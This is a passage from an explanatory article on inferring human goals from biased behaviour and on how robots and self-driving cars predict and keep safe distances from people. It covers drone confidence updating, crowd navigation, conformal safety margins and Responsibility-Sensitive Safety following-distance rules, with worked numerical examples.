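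When the software treated every biased person as noisily rational, with β = 10, it did very badly. Its answers could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. This assumption affected the results far more than which bias the person had. The same happened in a driving simulation.

Part of the damage comes from overconfidence. The logarithmic score penalises confident errors heavily, and a high β makes the software nearly certain after only a modest surprise, as with the lorry. A lower β would probably have done less harm, but the software would also have learned less from people who do plan well.

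The software didn't need an exact model of the bias to do much better. In many cases it needed only the type of bias, not its strength. When it modelled a short-sighted person using the wrong form of short-sightedness, it still did significantly better than with the noisily rational model.

How accurate the model has to be depends on the situation. If the software assumes that the driver behind the lorry looks 4 seconds ahead instead of 3, overtaking would still not seem worth the effort to the modelled driver, so the software draws no false conclusion. If it assumes 6 seconds, it assigns a 99% probability to the wrong goal.

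### Why a bias can reveal a goal

Chan and colleagues also found that biased people's goals can be easier to infer than rational people's, provided the software knows exactly how they are biased. In the random problems, the software inferred goals better from biased planners than from perfect ones for at least one strength of every bias except the altered rewards.

In their driving simulation, a driver wants to move into a lane that holds two slower cars, and the software has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars with any of the four weights, so the merge doesn't reveal the weight. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead also merge there if they care little about speed, but go off the road to pass the car in front if they care a lot.

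| Steps planned ahead | Log score | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The last column gives the scores as probabilities, where guessing among the four weights would score 25%. The scores are what we would expect if two of the four weights sent the three-step driver off the road and only one sent the five-step driver off.

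Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. If someone always picks the better of two options, their choices show only which one they prefer. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks the worse option 27% of the time if it is one point worse and 12% of the time if it is two points worse. The frequency of errors therefore shows how strongly the person prefers the better option, but only if β is already known.

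A bias helps us infer what people want when it makes people with different goals act differently. Short-sightedness doesn't always do this. The driver behind the lorry behaved the same way whatever she wanted, so her behaviour didn't reveal her goal. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which might work better in a laboratory than on a road.

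### The perfect planner and the perfect bungler

Chan's software was given the bias and had to infer the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what software can infer if it is given neither. They describe a person as a reward function R, which gives the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and includes every bias. The software's only data is the resulting behaviour, p(R).

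A driver who wants to go slowly and plans perfectly stays behind the lorry. So does a driver who wants to go fast and always picks the worst possible way of doing so. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with each goal what p would do with the reverse of that goal. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R)$$

The two pairs produce the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. Other unhelpful explanations are that the driver has no goals and acts by reflex, or that her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment.

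Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a goal and planner pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the sign of both the goal and the planner adds very little to the program, so the bungler explanation is about as simple as the rational one. The reflex explanation is close to the simplest possible, because it needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were, so its program is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and call it a conjecture.

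This is a bigger problem for a machine meant to help than for one that only has to forecast. Software that mistakes the driver for a bungler will still predict her correctly, as long as it pairs the wrong goal with the matching wrong planner. It goes wrong when it separates them, for example by competently pursuing the reversed goal on her behalf. Forecasts go wrong when two explanations fit everything recorded so far but predict different behaviour next. For example, "doesn't mind going slowly" and "looks only 3 seconds ahead" predict the same driving behind a lorry but not on a clear road.

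### Shared assumptions and extra evidence

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. An engineer can build some of these assumptions into a model, such as that drivers don't want to crash. That assumption rules out the bungler but doesn't settle the case of the lorry, because drivers who don't mind going slowly and drivers who fail to think ahead are both ordinary. Shared assumptions also vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

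Observing someone in more varied situations helps software infer what they want, if it already knows roughly how people plan. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that software can recover a noisily rational person's reward, up to a constant, by watching them pursue it in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that software can infer both a goal and each person's discount factor by observing enough people who share that goal, though drivers on the same road may not share one.

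The record may be incomplete. Perhaps the driver stayed behind the lorry because she could see a motorcycle that the sensors missed. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make a person's actions optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information could plausibly explain the actions without an odd goal or a bias. A robot working with someone can also ask the person questions, which a car can't do with a passing driver. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for explanations of the features it has learned least about from demonstrations.

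### Learning the bias from data

Another option is to learn the planner from records instead of assuming one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people planned routes on a grid. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar surroundings. They needed a second assumption because of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. In one version, they gave the software people's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 examples. In another, they started with a network trained to plan perfectly, assuming that people plan almost perfectly.

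The researchers tested 12 kinds of simulated person, half of whom also made random errors. They measured how much of the maximum reward a good planner could collect using the inferred goal, and how often the software predicted the person's moves after the walls in the grid had changed. The last two columns are for a short-sighted person who makes no random errors:

| Method | Reward, all 12 kinds | Reward, short-sighted | Moves predicted, short-sighted |
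|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 82.8% | 54.1% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 77.0% | 53.5% |
| Learned bias, some goals known | 89.5% | 81.0% | 54.9% |
| Learned bias, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 82.6% | 56.1% |
| Learned bias, neither aid | 2.6% | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 87.5% | 20.4% |

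Learning the bias worked best on average, but for this short-sighted person it was no better than assuming perfect planning.

The network with neither aid inferred worthless goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, yet it predicted moves better than any other method. The exact calculation came closest to the short-sighted person's goal but predicted the moves worst. Prediction accuracy was low for every method, partly because many squares have several equally good moves. These results suggest that success at inferring what someone wants is weak evidence of success at predicting what they will do, and vice versa.

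Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a bias is much smaller than the loss from planning with an approximate network. For a person who plans perfectly, the exact calculation yielded 98.1% of the reward, while the network with some known goals yielded 86.9%. But when that person also made random errors, the exact calculation yielded only 8.7%, against 91.4% for the network. Their conclusion fits people who make no random errors, but all drivers make some. Shah and colleagues expected better networks to improve the results for learned biases.

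### When small errors stay small

No model of a person will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging and one encouraging result about how errors in the model affect the inferred reward.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, as steering does. However closely a model matches a person's behaviour, the squared error in the inferred goal can still be more than half its maximum possible value. To illustrate the proof, suppose the record contains a steering angle of 3.217 degrees. The person behaves as the model predicts, except that if they have one particular goal, they strongly prefer angles extremely close to 3.217. The model omits this quirk, so the software attributes the angle to another goal. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because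 the quirk has to coincide with the actions in the record.

The encouraging result rules such people out. It requires, roughly, that an action which becomes less attractive as a weight in the reward rises does not become attractive again as the weight rises further. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c} \, D$$

Here θ* stands for the person's true weights and θ̃ for the inferred ones. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with the same goal. The constant c is larger when the probability of an action changes more sharply with the weights. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error.

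The lorry example doesn't contradict this, because the large error in the inferred goal comes from a large error in the predicted behaviour. D for the driver's choice to stay behind is about 25, compared with 0.7 for predicting 50/50 when the person is certain to act one way, even though three seconds of foresight may not sound very different from ten.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for short-sighted people, with n actions, a maximum reward R_max, an assumed discount factor d and a true one d*:

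$$D \le \frac{2 n R_{\max}}{(1-d)(1-d^*)} \, |d - d^*|$$

This bound is too loose to be useful as a number. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3, an assumed discount factor of 0.98 and a true one of 0.90, it allows D to be as high as 1,200. The experiments are better evidence. They simulated people in three grid worlds who were either short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping, and the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than D.

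The researchers also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The software had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so software that assumes players are skilled can mistake the crash site for the place where they wanted to land. The researchers made the software's model of the players more realistic by mixing in a growing share of a network trained to imitate them, and the software's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. This method guarantees that the model gets closer to how the players actually behave, while correcting one bias and leaving another in place does not.

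Other theoretical work is less reassuring. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that nearly all the standard models of behaviour are sensitive to a wrong discount factor, although its test was strict and required exact agreement. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that even a small error in the discount factor doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. Hong and colleagues assume that the records identify a single goal. Without that assumption, many rewards can fit the same behaviour, and the software may choose one far from the true one.

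According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error in an inferred reward stays limited when the software applies it in new settings if a goal slightly different from the person's own would fully explain their behaviour. A slightly wrong β meets this condition because it only rescales the reward. The result doesn't cover the driver behind the lorry, since the goal that best explains her behaviour is far from her own.

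### Ice, crossings and overtaking

Sometimes no goal explains the behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. The inference software started with the driver's true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice, random errors and a different discount factor. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted driver mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

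The simulated people in these studies had biases that researchers chose for them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used records of real people playing two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Their software learns one reward for all the players, together with several planners that look different distances ahead. On the highway these range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Another part of the software decides how much to rely on each planner in each situation. Kim and colleagues tested how often the models predicted a player's next action in rounds they had not trained on:

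| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goal inference, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Goal inference with varying foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Limiting foresight improved the forecasts by about ten percentage points in both games. It changed the inferred goals much less. The rewards from the two goal-based methods were almost as similar to each other as those from repeated runs of a single method.

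Behaviour cloning, which infers no goal, still predicted single actions best. On the highway, the simple rule did just as well. When the models played whole rounds, the one with varying foresight came slightly closer than cloning to the players' success rates. All the test rounds came from the same games and players as the training data, so the experiment did not test forecasts in unfamiliar situations, where knowing the goal should help most.

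## A drone that trusts its prediction less when a pedestrian surprises it

Software that infers people's goals from their behaviour can attribute odd movements to the wrong goal. Fisac and colleagues designed a drone that responds to odd movements without explaining them. It uses a noisily rational model of a walking person, but treats the rationality coefficient β as a measure of how well the model is working rather than how sensible the person is. When the pedestrian does something unlikely under the model, the drone lowers its estimate of β, which spreads the forecast over more places. The method targets the kind of mistake Zoox reported, in which a robotaxi was too confident that another car would keep coming.

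Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but if the drone's model doesn't include the spill, her detour seems pointless. A lower β makes the drone more careful whether she is acting irrationally or the model is missing something.

### Updating the confidence

The model assumes that the person wants to reach a known place by the shortest route. It values each step by how far she would have to walk in total if she took that step and then headed straight for her goal, so a step to the side is worth less than a step forward. After every step, the software applies Bayes' rule:

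$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x; \beta) \, b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x; \beta') \, b(\beta')}$$

Here b(β) is the software's probability for a value of β before the step, and P(u | x; β) is the probability of the step u from position x under the noisily rational formula with that β. The drone uses about ten values of β, few enough to update very quickly.

Two values are enough for an example (the numbers are invented). With a high β, the person steps straight towards her goal with a probability of 90%, and veers left or right with a probability of 5% each. With β = 0, each of the three has a probability of one third. The software starts out 90% confident in the high value, and then she veers left. Its confidence becomes

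$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{3}} \approx 0.57$$

If she veers left again, it falls to 0.17. The forecast widens as the confidence drops:

| | Confidence in the high β | Chance that her next step is to the left | Chance that her next three steps are all to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any surprise | 90% | 8% | 0.4% |
| After one step to the left | 57% | 17% | 1.6% |
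| After two | 17% | 29% | 3.1% |

Suppose the drone's route crosses a spot that the pedestrian can reach only by taking three steps to the left. With a 1% limit on risk, the drone can use that route at the start, but after a single surprise it has to pass further away. It takes four ordinary steps to undo the effect of two surprises.

A long run of ordinary steps could make the software overconfident. In this example, after 20 ordinary steps it would take 12 surprises to bring the confidence back below one half. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the probabilities of the different β values slightly closer together between observations, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

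Lowering β doesn't help the software work out where the pedestrian is going. Even after she has veered left twice, the forecast treats a step to the right as just as likely as another to the left, so the drone also keeps away from places on her right. If the software has a list of likely destinations, it can estimate β and the destination together, and it becomes cautious only when her movements fit none of them.

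### What the drone did around real walkers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with two that kept β fixed, a confident one at 10 and an unconfident one at 0.05.

When people walked straight to a goal the drones knew about, all three drones performed about equally well. In the next set of walks, people stepped around a coffee spill that the drones didn't know about. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer to reach their destination. In the last set, people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one. The three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner than the others.

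The unconfident drone came closer to people avoiding the spill, even though a low β is supposed to make it cautious. Fisac and colleagues do not explain this. It may be because a very wide forecast gives each place a low probability. The test room had a floor of about 13.4 m², and the drone had to stay out of a 30 cm square around the person. If she were equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance of her being too close to any given drone position would be only 0.7%, which is within the limit, although the drone's margin for its own flying errors would raise that chance. If a robot judges each place separately, widening its forecast therefore makes it more careful only up to a point.

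### What the safety guarantee leaves out

The guarantee combines a worst-case calculation about the drone with a forecast about the person. Engineers calculate in advance how far the drone can stray from its planned path, for example in wind up to an assumed strength. The planner adds that margin around the drone and checks the chance that the person will be inside it. The margin holds whatever the person does, but the accuracy of the collision probability depends on the forecast.

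The drone also approximates the risk of the whole flight as the highest risk at any single moment. A path with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments therefore passes the 1% test, though the total risk could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan as the danger becomes clearer.

Replanning doesn't help if the person is already too close when she does something unexpected. The drone's planned speed is at most 0.25 m/s in each direction, while the person walks at about 1 m/s. It can't escape by flying over her, because the forbidden square applies at every height. If she turns straight towards it from less than about 60 cm away, it can't get clear in time, even if its confidence drops to zero immediately. A faster drone would have more time to react, but so far the method doesn't protect against the first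 surprising step.

The model ignores any reaction the pedestrian might have to the drone, because the drone doesn't rely on her moving aside. The experiment can't test this simplification, because its pedestrians were replayed recordings that could not react. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but they leave interaction and groups of people to future work.

### Everywhere a person could reach

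A robot can avoid relying on probabilities by staying out of the forward reachable set, which is every place the person could get to in time. Someone walking at 1 m/s from the middle of the drone's test room could be almost anywhere except the corners after 2 seconds. A robot that avoids the whole set is safe as long as the person's assumed top speed is right, but it may have nowhere to go.

*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) shrinks this region using what the robot has observed. At each step, the software discards actions whose probability is below a threshold and treats the rest as equally possible. It also works out how each possible action would change its estimates about the person, since those estimates affect which actions it discards next.

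Suppose the software expects a pedestrian to head for one of two doors, but she walks straight between them to a third it doesn't know about. At each step, the model gives walking straight ahead a probability of, say, 20%. The probability of five such steps in a row is only 0.03%, so the place five steps ahead counts as safe in an ordinary probabilistic forecast. With a threshold of 10%, walking straight ahead passes the test at every step, so that place stays in the danger region, but a threshold of 25% would rule out the action she is taking.

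In a simulation of this situation, the robot using an ordinary Bayesian forecast collided with the person, while the one using the new method went around her. The researchers also tried the situation with a small wheeled robot and a human participant. The method still relies on the model to separate likely actions from unlikely ones, but it doesn't need the exact probabilities. Some safe-distance rules instead fix the limits on people's behaviour in advance.

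Bansal and colleagues also calculated how long a robot needs to recognise that a pedestrian is predictable. The software starts by assigning a 90% probability to her moving at random, though she is walking roughly straight. If she walks perfectly straight, it takes 3.2 seconds to assign a 90% probability to her being predictable. If she keeps veering by 15 degrees, it can take 11.2 seconds, by which time she has probably left the room. A robot that starts out cautious may therefore stay cautious for the whole encounter.

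### Why robots freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem, in which a planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a person could get through.

Wide forecasts are one reason a robot may find no path, and better predictions can help in a thin crowd. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect predictions of each person's path would not solve the problem. If three people, each 50 cm across, walk side by side and evenly spaced towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide, the gaps are about 38 cm wide, too narrow for a robot 50 cm across. Even an accurate forecast of their present paths shows no way through. In practice they would probably move closer together to let the robot past, but the planner doesn't account for how the robot's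 movement could change theirs. Each extra person takes up more free space, so in a dense enough crowd the planner finds no path.

A planner could instead assume that everyone will get out of the way. Trautman rejects this, because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. The proposed solution forecasts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with separate forecasts for each of them, and then reduces the probability of any combination in which two paths come close at the same time. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the probability by

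$$1 - \alpha \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

where d is the distance between them, h sets the size of the safety margin and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at distance h, and 0.99 at 3h. The software looks for the most probable combination of paths and moves the robot one step along its own. If somebody doesn't make room, new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them.

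This model relies on cooperation more than on rationality. It assumes that people and robots share the work of avoiding each other, without calculating what each person would gain by stepping aside. The drone instead assumes that it must do all the avoiding itself, which is cautious around one person but could leave it stuck in a crowd.

### Lunchtime in a university cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A roughly torso-sized robot wearing a sun hat had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. The researchers completed 488 runs, some controlled by one of several planners and others by a person using a remote control. They counted a run as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the operator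 had to stop the robot.

A planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, compared with 19% of 108 runs for the best cooperative planner. Without this model, the robot tended to creep along the walls, where it could not steer precisely enough. A third planner only moved straight ahead when the way was clear. It was always safe, but it stopped moving in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

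The comparison of 63% with 19% exaggerates the benefit of cooperation, because the cooperative planner did a larger share of its runs in sparse crowds. Reweighting its results to match the other planner's mix of crowd densities raises its share of unsafe runs to about 32%, still half the other planner's rate. Both planners nearly always failed in the densest crowds, above about 0.8 people per square metre. An operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it.

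Not everyone cooperated. One patron noticed that the robot was turning on the spot to look for a clear path, and moved around with it to stay in its way. When people do cooperate, they take on some of the inconvenience of the robot's journey by stepping aside for it.

### Switching between simple and costly models

A robot doesn't always need an elaborate model of people. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* gives a simulated car three models of another driver. The simplest assumes that the driver keeps the same speed and direction. The second assumes that the driver pursues a goal but expects the car to keep its speed and direction, and planning with it takes about twice as long as with the first. The third is the model from the merging studies, in which the driver responds to the car's plan, and planning with it is slowest.

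The car switches to a more complex model if

$$\text{estimated gain in reward} > \lambda \times \text{extra computing time}$$

where λ is the price its designers put on computing time. Working out the gain exactly would require planning with the costly model, which would defeat the purpose. The software instead estimates how a better forecast would change the car's next move, starting from the plan it already has. It can jump straight to the most complex model in an emergency, but steps down one model at a time.

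In one test, the car wanted to merge into a gap that was too small unless the other driver yielded. Only the most complex model predicted that the driver would yield. The switching car used that model for the merge and a simpler one afterwards, so it got nearly as much reward with much less computation. When λ was higher, it switched later and took longer to merge. In another test, the car had to make room for a driver who wanted to enter its lane. The switching car did better than the two simpler models, but a version with a high λ did much worse, because the software looks only one step ahead and the benefit of making room came later.

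Unlike the drone, which becomes cautious when its model predicts badly, the car changes models only if a better forecast would improve its driving. A wrong forecast about someone far behind the car may not be worth correcting. But the designers have to choose λ well, and in these tests, all run in simulation, they set it separately for each situation, at values from 0.01 to 5.

### Calibrated forecasts in 2025 and 2026

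In much recent work, engineers measure how wrong a predictor usually is and add a safety margin to match, usually with conformal prediction. They compare the predictor's past forecasts with what people did, and sort the errors by size. To get a margin that 95% of new errors will stay within, they take the 95th smallest of 99 errors. If that error is 1.2 metres, the robot keeps 1.2 metres further from each predicted position. For a 99% margin they need at least 99 errors, and with exactly 99 they must use the largest.

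The method works with any predictor and doesn't require people to be rational. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) applies it to camera-based forecasts of where each of a person's joints will be. But new situations must resemble the recorded ones, and the robot's own behaviour can prevent this. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that a robot with a new safety margin moves differently, so the people around it react differently and the previously recorded prediction errors no longer apply.

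They run the robot with the new margin, record the errors again, recalculate the margin, and repeat until it settles. They prove that it will settle if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next round. In simulations with two or three vehicles or robots, this improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The other vehicles and robots were also controlled by software planners, which react more consistently than people do.

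A calibrated margin can still freeze a robot if it is too wide. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared their robot with an earlier one that also adjusted its margins as it moved. In one simulation with eight people walking towards the robot, the earlier one never reached its goal within the time limit, and its runs averaged 102 seconds. CoCoNav averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of runs. Its planner penalises paths that enter the margins, so it can always produce a path, which a separate check then compares with the margins. If the path fails, the robot tries holding still, slowing down or turning while braking, and if none of those passes, it makes an emergency stop.

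Across nine simulated settings, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. But each setting had only ten runs, and a robot with a true collision rate of 25% would avoid any collision in about one of every 18 sets of ten runs. In a separate comparison in one of these settings, CoCoNav collided in 20% of runs and the earlier method in 10%, although the earlier method reached its goal far less often. The researchers also ran CoCoNav on a real four-legged robot, but only as a demonstration.

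Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone over the long run. The limit is the sum of the designers' target rate, an allowance that shrinks over time, and the share of moments when the sensors missed somebody or no available move passed the check. The allowance shrinks slowly, and is still 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps if a tuning constant in the formula equals 1. The limit applies only to the average over all steps, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular encounter with a pedestrian.

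## Safe-distance rules that assume only reasonable behaviour

The drone, the cafeteria robot and the robots with calibrated margins all start from a forecast of where people will go. A car can instead keep enough distance to cope with anything other people might reasonably do, without estimating how likely each action is. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

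RSS is an attempt to quantify the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. No driver can prepare for the worst that everyone else could do. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no escape if the drivers around it all steer into it. Drivers therefore assume that others will behave badly only within limits, and RSS defines those limits. Its rules are to avoid hitting anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something others give, to be careful where visibility is poor, and to avoid a crash whenever the car can do so without causing another.

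Mobileye's researchers also wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and aimed for a rate a thousand times lower. Showing statistically that a car met this target would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

### The following distance, term by term

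Suppose one car is following another in a single lane when the front car brakes hard. The rear car responds after a time t. In the worst case that RSS covers, it speeds up at a rate a until then, and afterwards brakes at only b_rear, the gentlest braking that RSS allows in a dangerous situation. The front car brakes at b_front, the hardest braking that RSS requires others to prepare for.

A vehicle braking steadily at b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2b. The gap has to be at least the rear car's whole stopping distance minus the front car's:

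$$d_{\min} = v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\text{front}}}$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_rear = 4 m/s² and b_front = 8 m/s², the terms are:

| Term | What it measures | Distance |
|---|---|---|
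| v_r t | Travel at the original speed before responding | 10.0 m |
| ½at² | Extra travel from speeding up | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + at)²/2b_rear | Braking from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m |
| −v_f²/2b_front | Front car's stopping distance | −25.0 m |
| Minimum gap | | 43.2 m |

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. This is enough because the rear car brakes more gently, so once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

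Only b_front concerns another person. The formula doesn't depend on why the driver ahead brakes, so it covers someone avoiding a dog and someone who has confused the pedals. The other three settings are commitments about the car's own behaviour. With a minimum braking rate of 6 m/s² instead of 4, the car would need a gap of only 24 metres, but it would have to brake at least that hard whenever the gap became too short, and the people behind it would have to react.

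Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car obeying this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front driver stays within the braking limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for movement along a lane using a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step. The proof covers only planning and assumes that the sensors have measured the gap and the speeds correctly, whereas in the Tempe crash perception failed first.

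### What a wider gap costs

If the rule assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², that car's stopping distance rises from 25 to 33 metres and the gap falls to about 35 metres. This table shows the effect on a lane of five-metre cars, all travelling at 20 m/s and keeping exactly the minimum gap:

| Hardest braking assumed | Gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 34.8 m | 1.7 | 1,810 |
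| 8 m/s² | 43.2 m | 2.2 | 1,500 |
| 10 m/s² | 48.2 m | 2.4 | 1,350 |
| No limit | 68.2 m | 3.4 | 980 |

Raising the front car's assumed braking from 6 to 8 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by about a sixth, so everyone in the queue waits longer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the last row, which assumes the front car could stop instantly, because traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. Such stops do happen, though, when the front car hits something.

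The shorter gap is risky if the assumption is wrong. Suppose the car behind has left a gap of 35 metres and the front driver brakes at 8 m/s². If the car behind does only the minimum that RSS requires, it hits the front car at about 29 km/h. If it also brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with about 20 metres to spare.

Wide gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in. Someone who pulls into the middle of a 43-metre gap leaves about 19 metres in front and behind. Under RSS, that driver is at fault for a reckless cut-in, but the car behind still has to restore its distance. If it drives 2 m/s slower than before, this takes 12 seconds. The drivers behind it slow down too, and once the gap reopens, another driver can cut in.

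A car that obeys RSS would have trouble joining such a lane. At equal speeds it needs a 91-metre space, with 43 metres in front, 43 metres behind and 5 metres for its own length. If everyone keeps only the minimum gap, no space that large appears, and the car is stuck like a robot in a dense crowd. This calculation ignores the uneven gaps real drivers leave, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues share the concern. They want RSS to allow agile driving because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

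### Pedestrians and blind spots

At crossings and junctions, RSS assumes that people follow the rules. Suppose the woman at the crossing has a red light and the car approaching at 50 km/h has a green light. Under RSS, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car is more than about 37 metres away (with the same settings as before), it must brake and let her cross. If she steps out 12 metres in front of it, it hits her at about 38 km/h even if it responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², and RSS does not hold it responsible.

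A planner that relied on a forecast might have slowed down beforehand. RSS doesn't require this, however restless she looks. But RSS sets only a minimum, so a planner can drive more carefully.

On a residential street pedestrians have priority, so the car must allow for them to move in any direction. For someone standing still, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², so the car must stay 50 centimetres away. For someone running at 10 km/h they give a distance of roughly 15 metres, although their formula gives about 5 with the same settings.

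A parked van may be hiding a child. But if the car had to assume that something might emerge at any speed from behind every obstruction, it could hardly pull out of a side road. RSS therefore limits the speed the car must assume for hidden road users to what is reasonable, given the place and who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the car can assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump out in front of it.

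That assumption greatly affects how fast the car can go. Suppose a child running out from behind the van first becomes visible 5 metres ahead. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it passes the van at 21 km/h or less. If the rules class the child's behaviour as unreasonable, the car can pass at the speed limit, which saves its passengers a few seconds and puts nearly all of the risk on the child.

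### Rule-breakers and blameless crashes

When another driver breaks the rules of RSS, the car must still avoid a crash if it can do so without breaking them towards anyone else. It may swerve into an empty lane, for example, but not into a cyclist. To check whether a manoeuvre will work, the software assumes that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking as they are now, so RSS does use a crude forecast here. If the other vehicle's route is unknown, the car has to be ready for every route it might take, which in Cruise's left turn would have included the speeding car going straight on.

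The guarantee is that the car will never cause a crash, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will never be in one. If all road users followed the rules, there would be no collisions, a situation that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. On real roads, a crash can happen even though nobody involved has broken the rules.

A car is following another at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If both brake at 10 m/s² and the other settings stay the same, RSS allows a gap of 20 metres. The driver in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that the car behind could not see. If the car behind has no room to swerve, it has about 25 metres to stop and hits the stationary vehicle at roughly 95 km/h. Under RSS, the car behind may assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front, so it is not responsible. The driver who made the mistake was not in the collision,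 and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can blame that driver.

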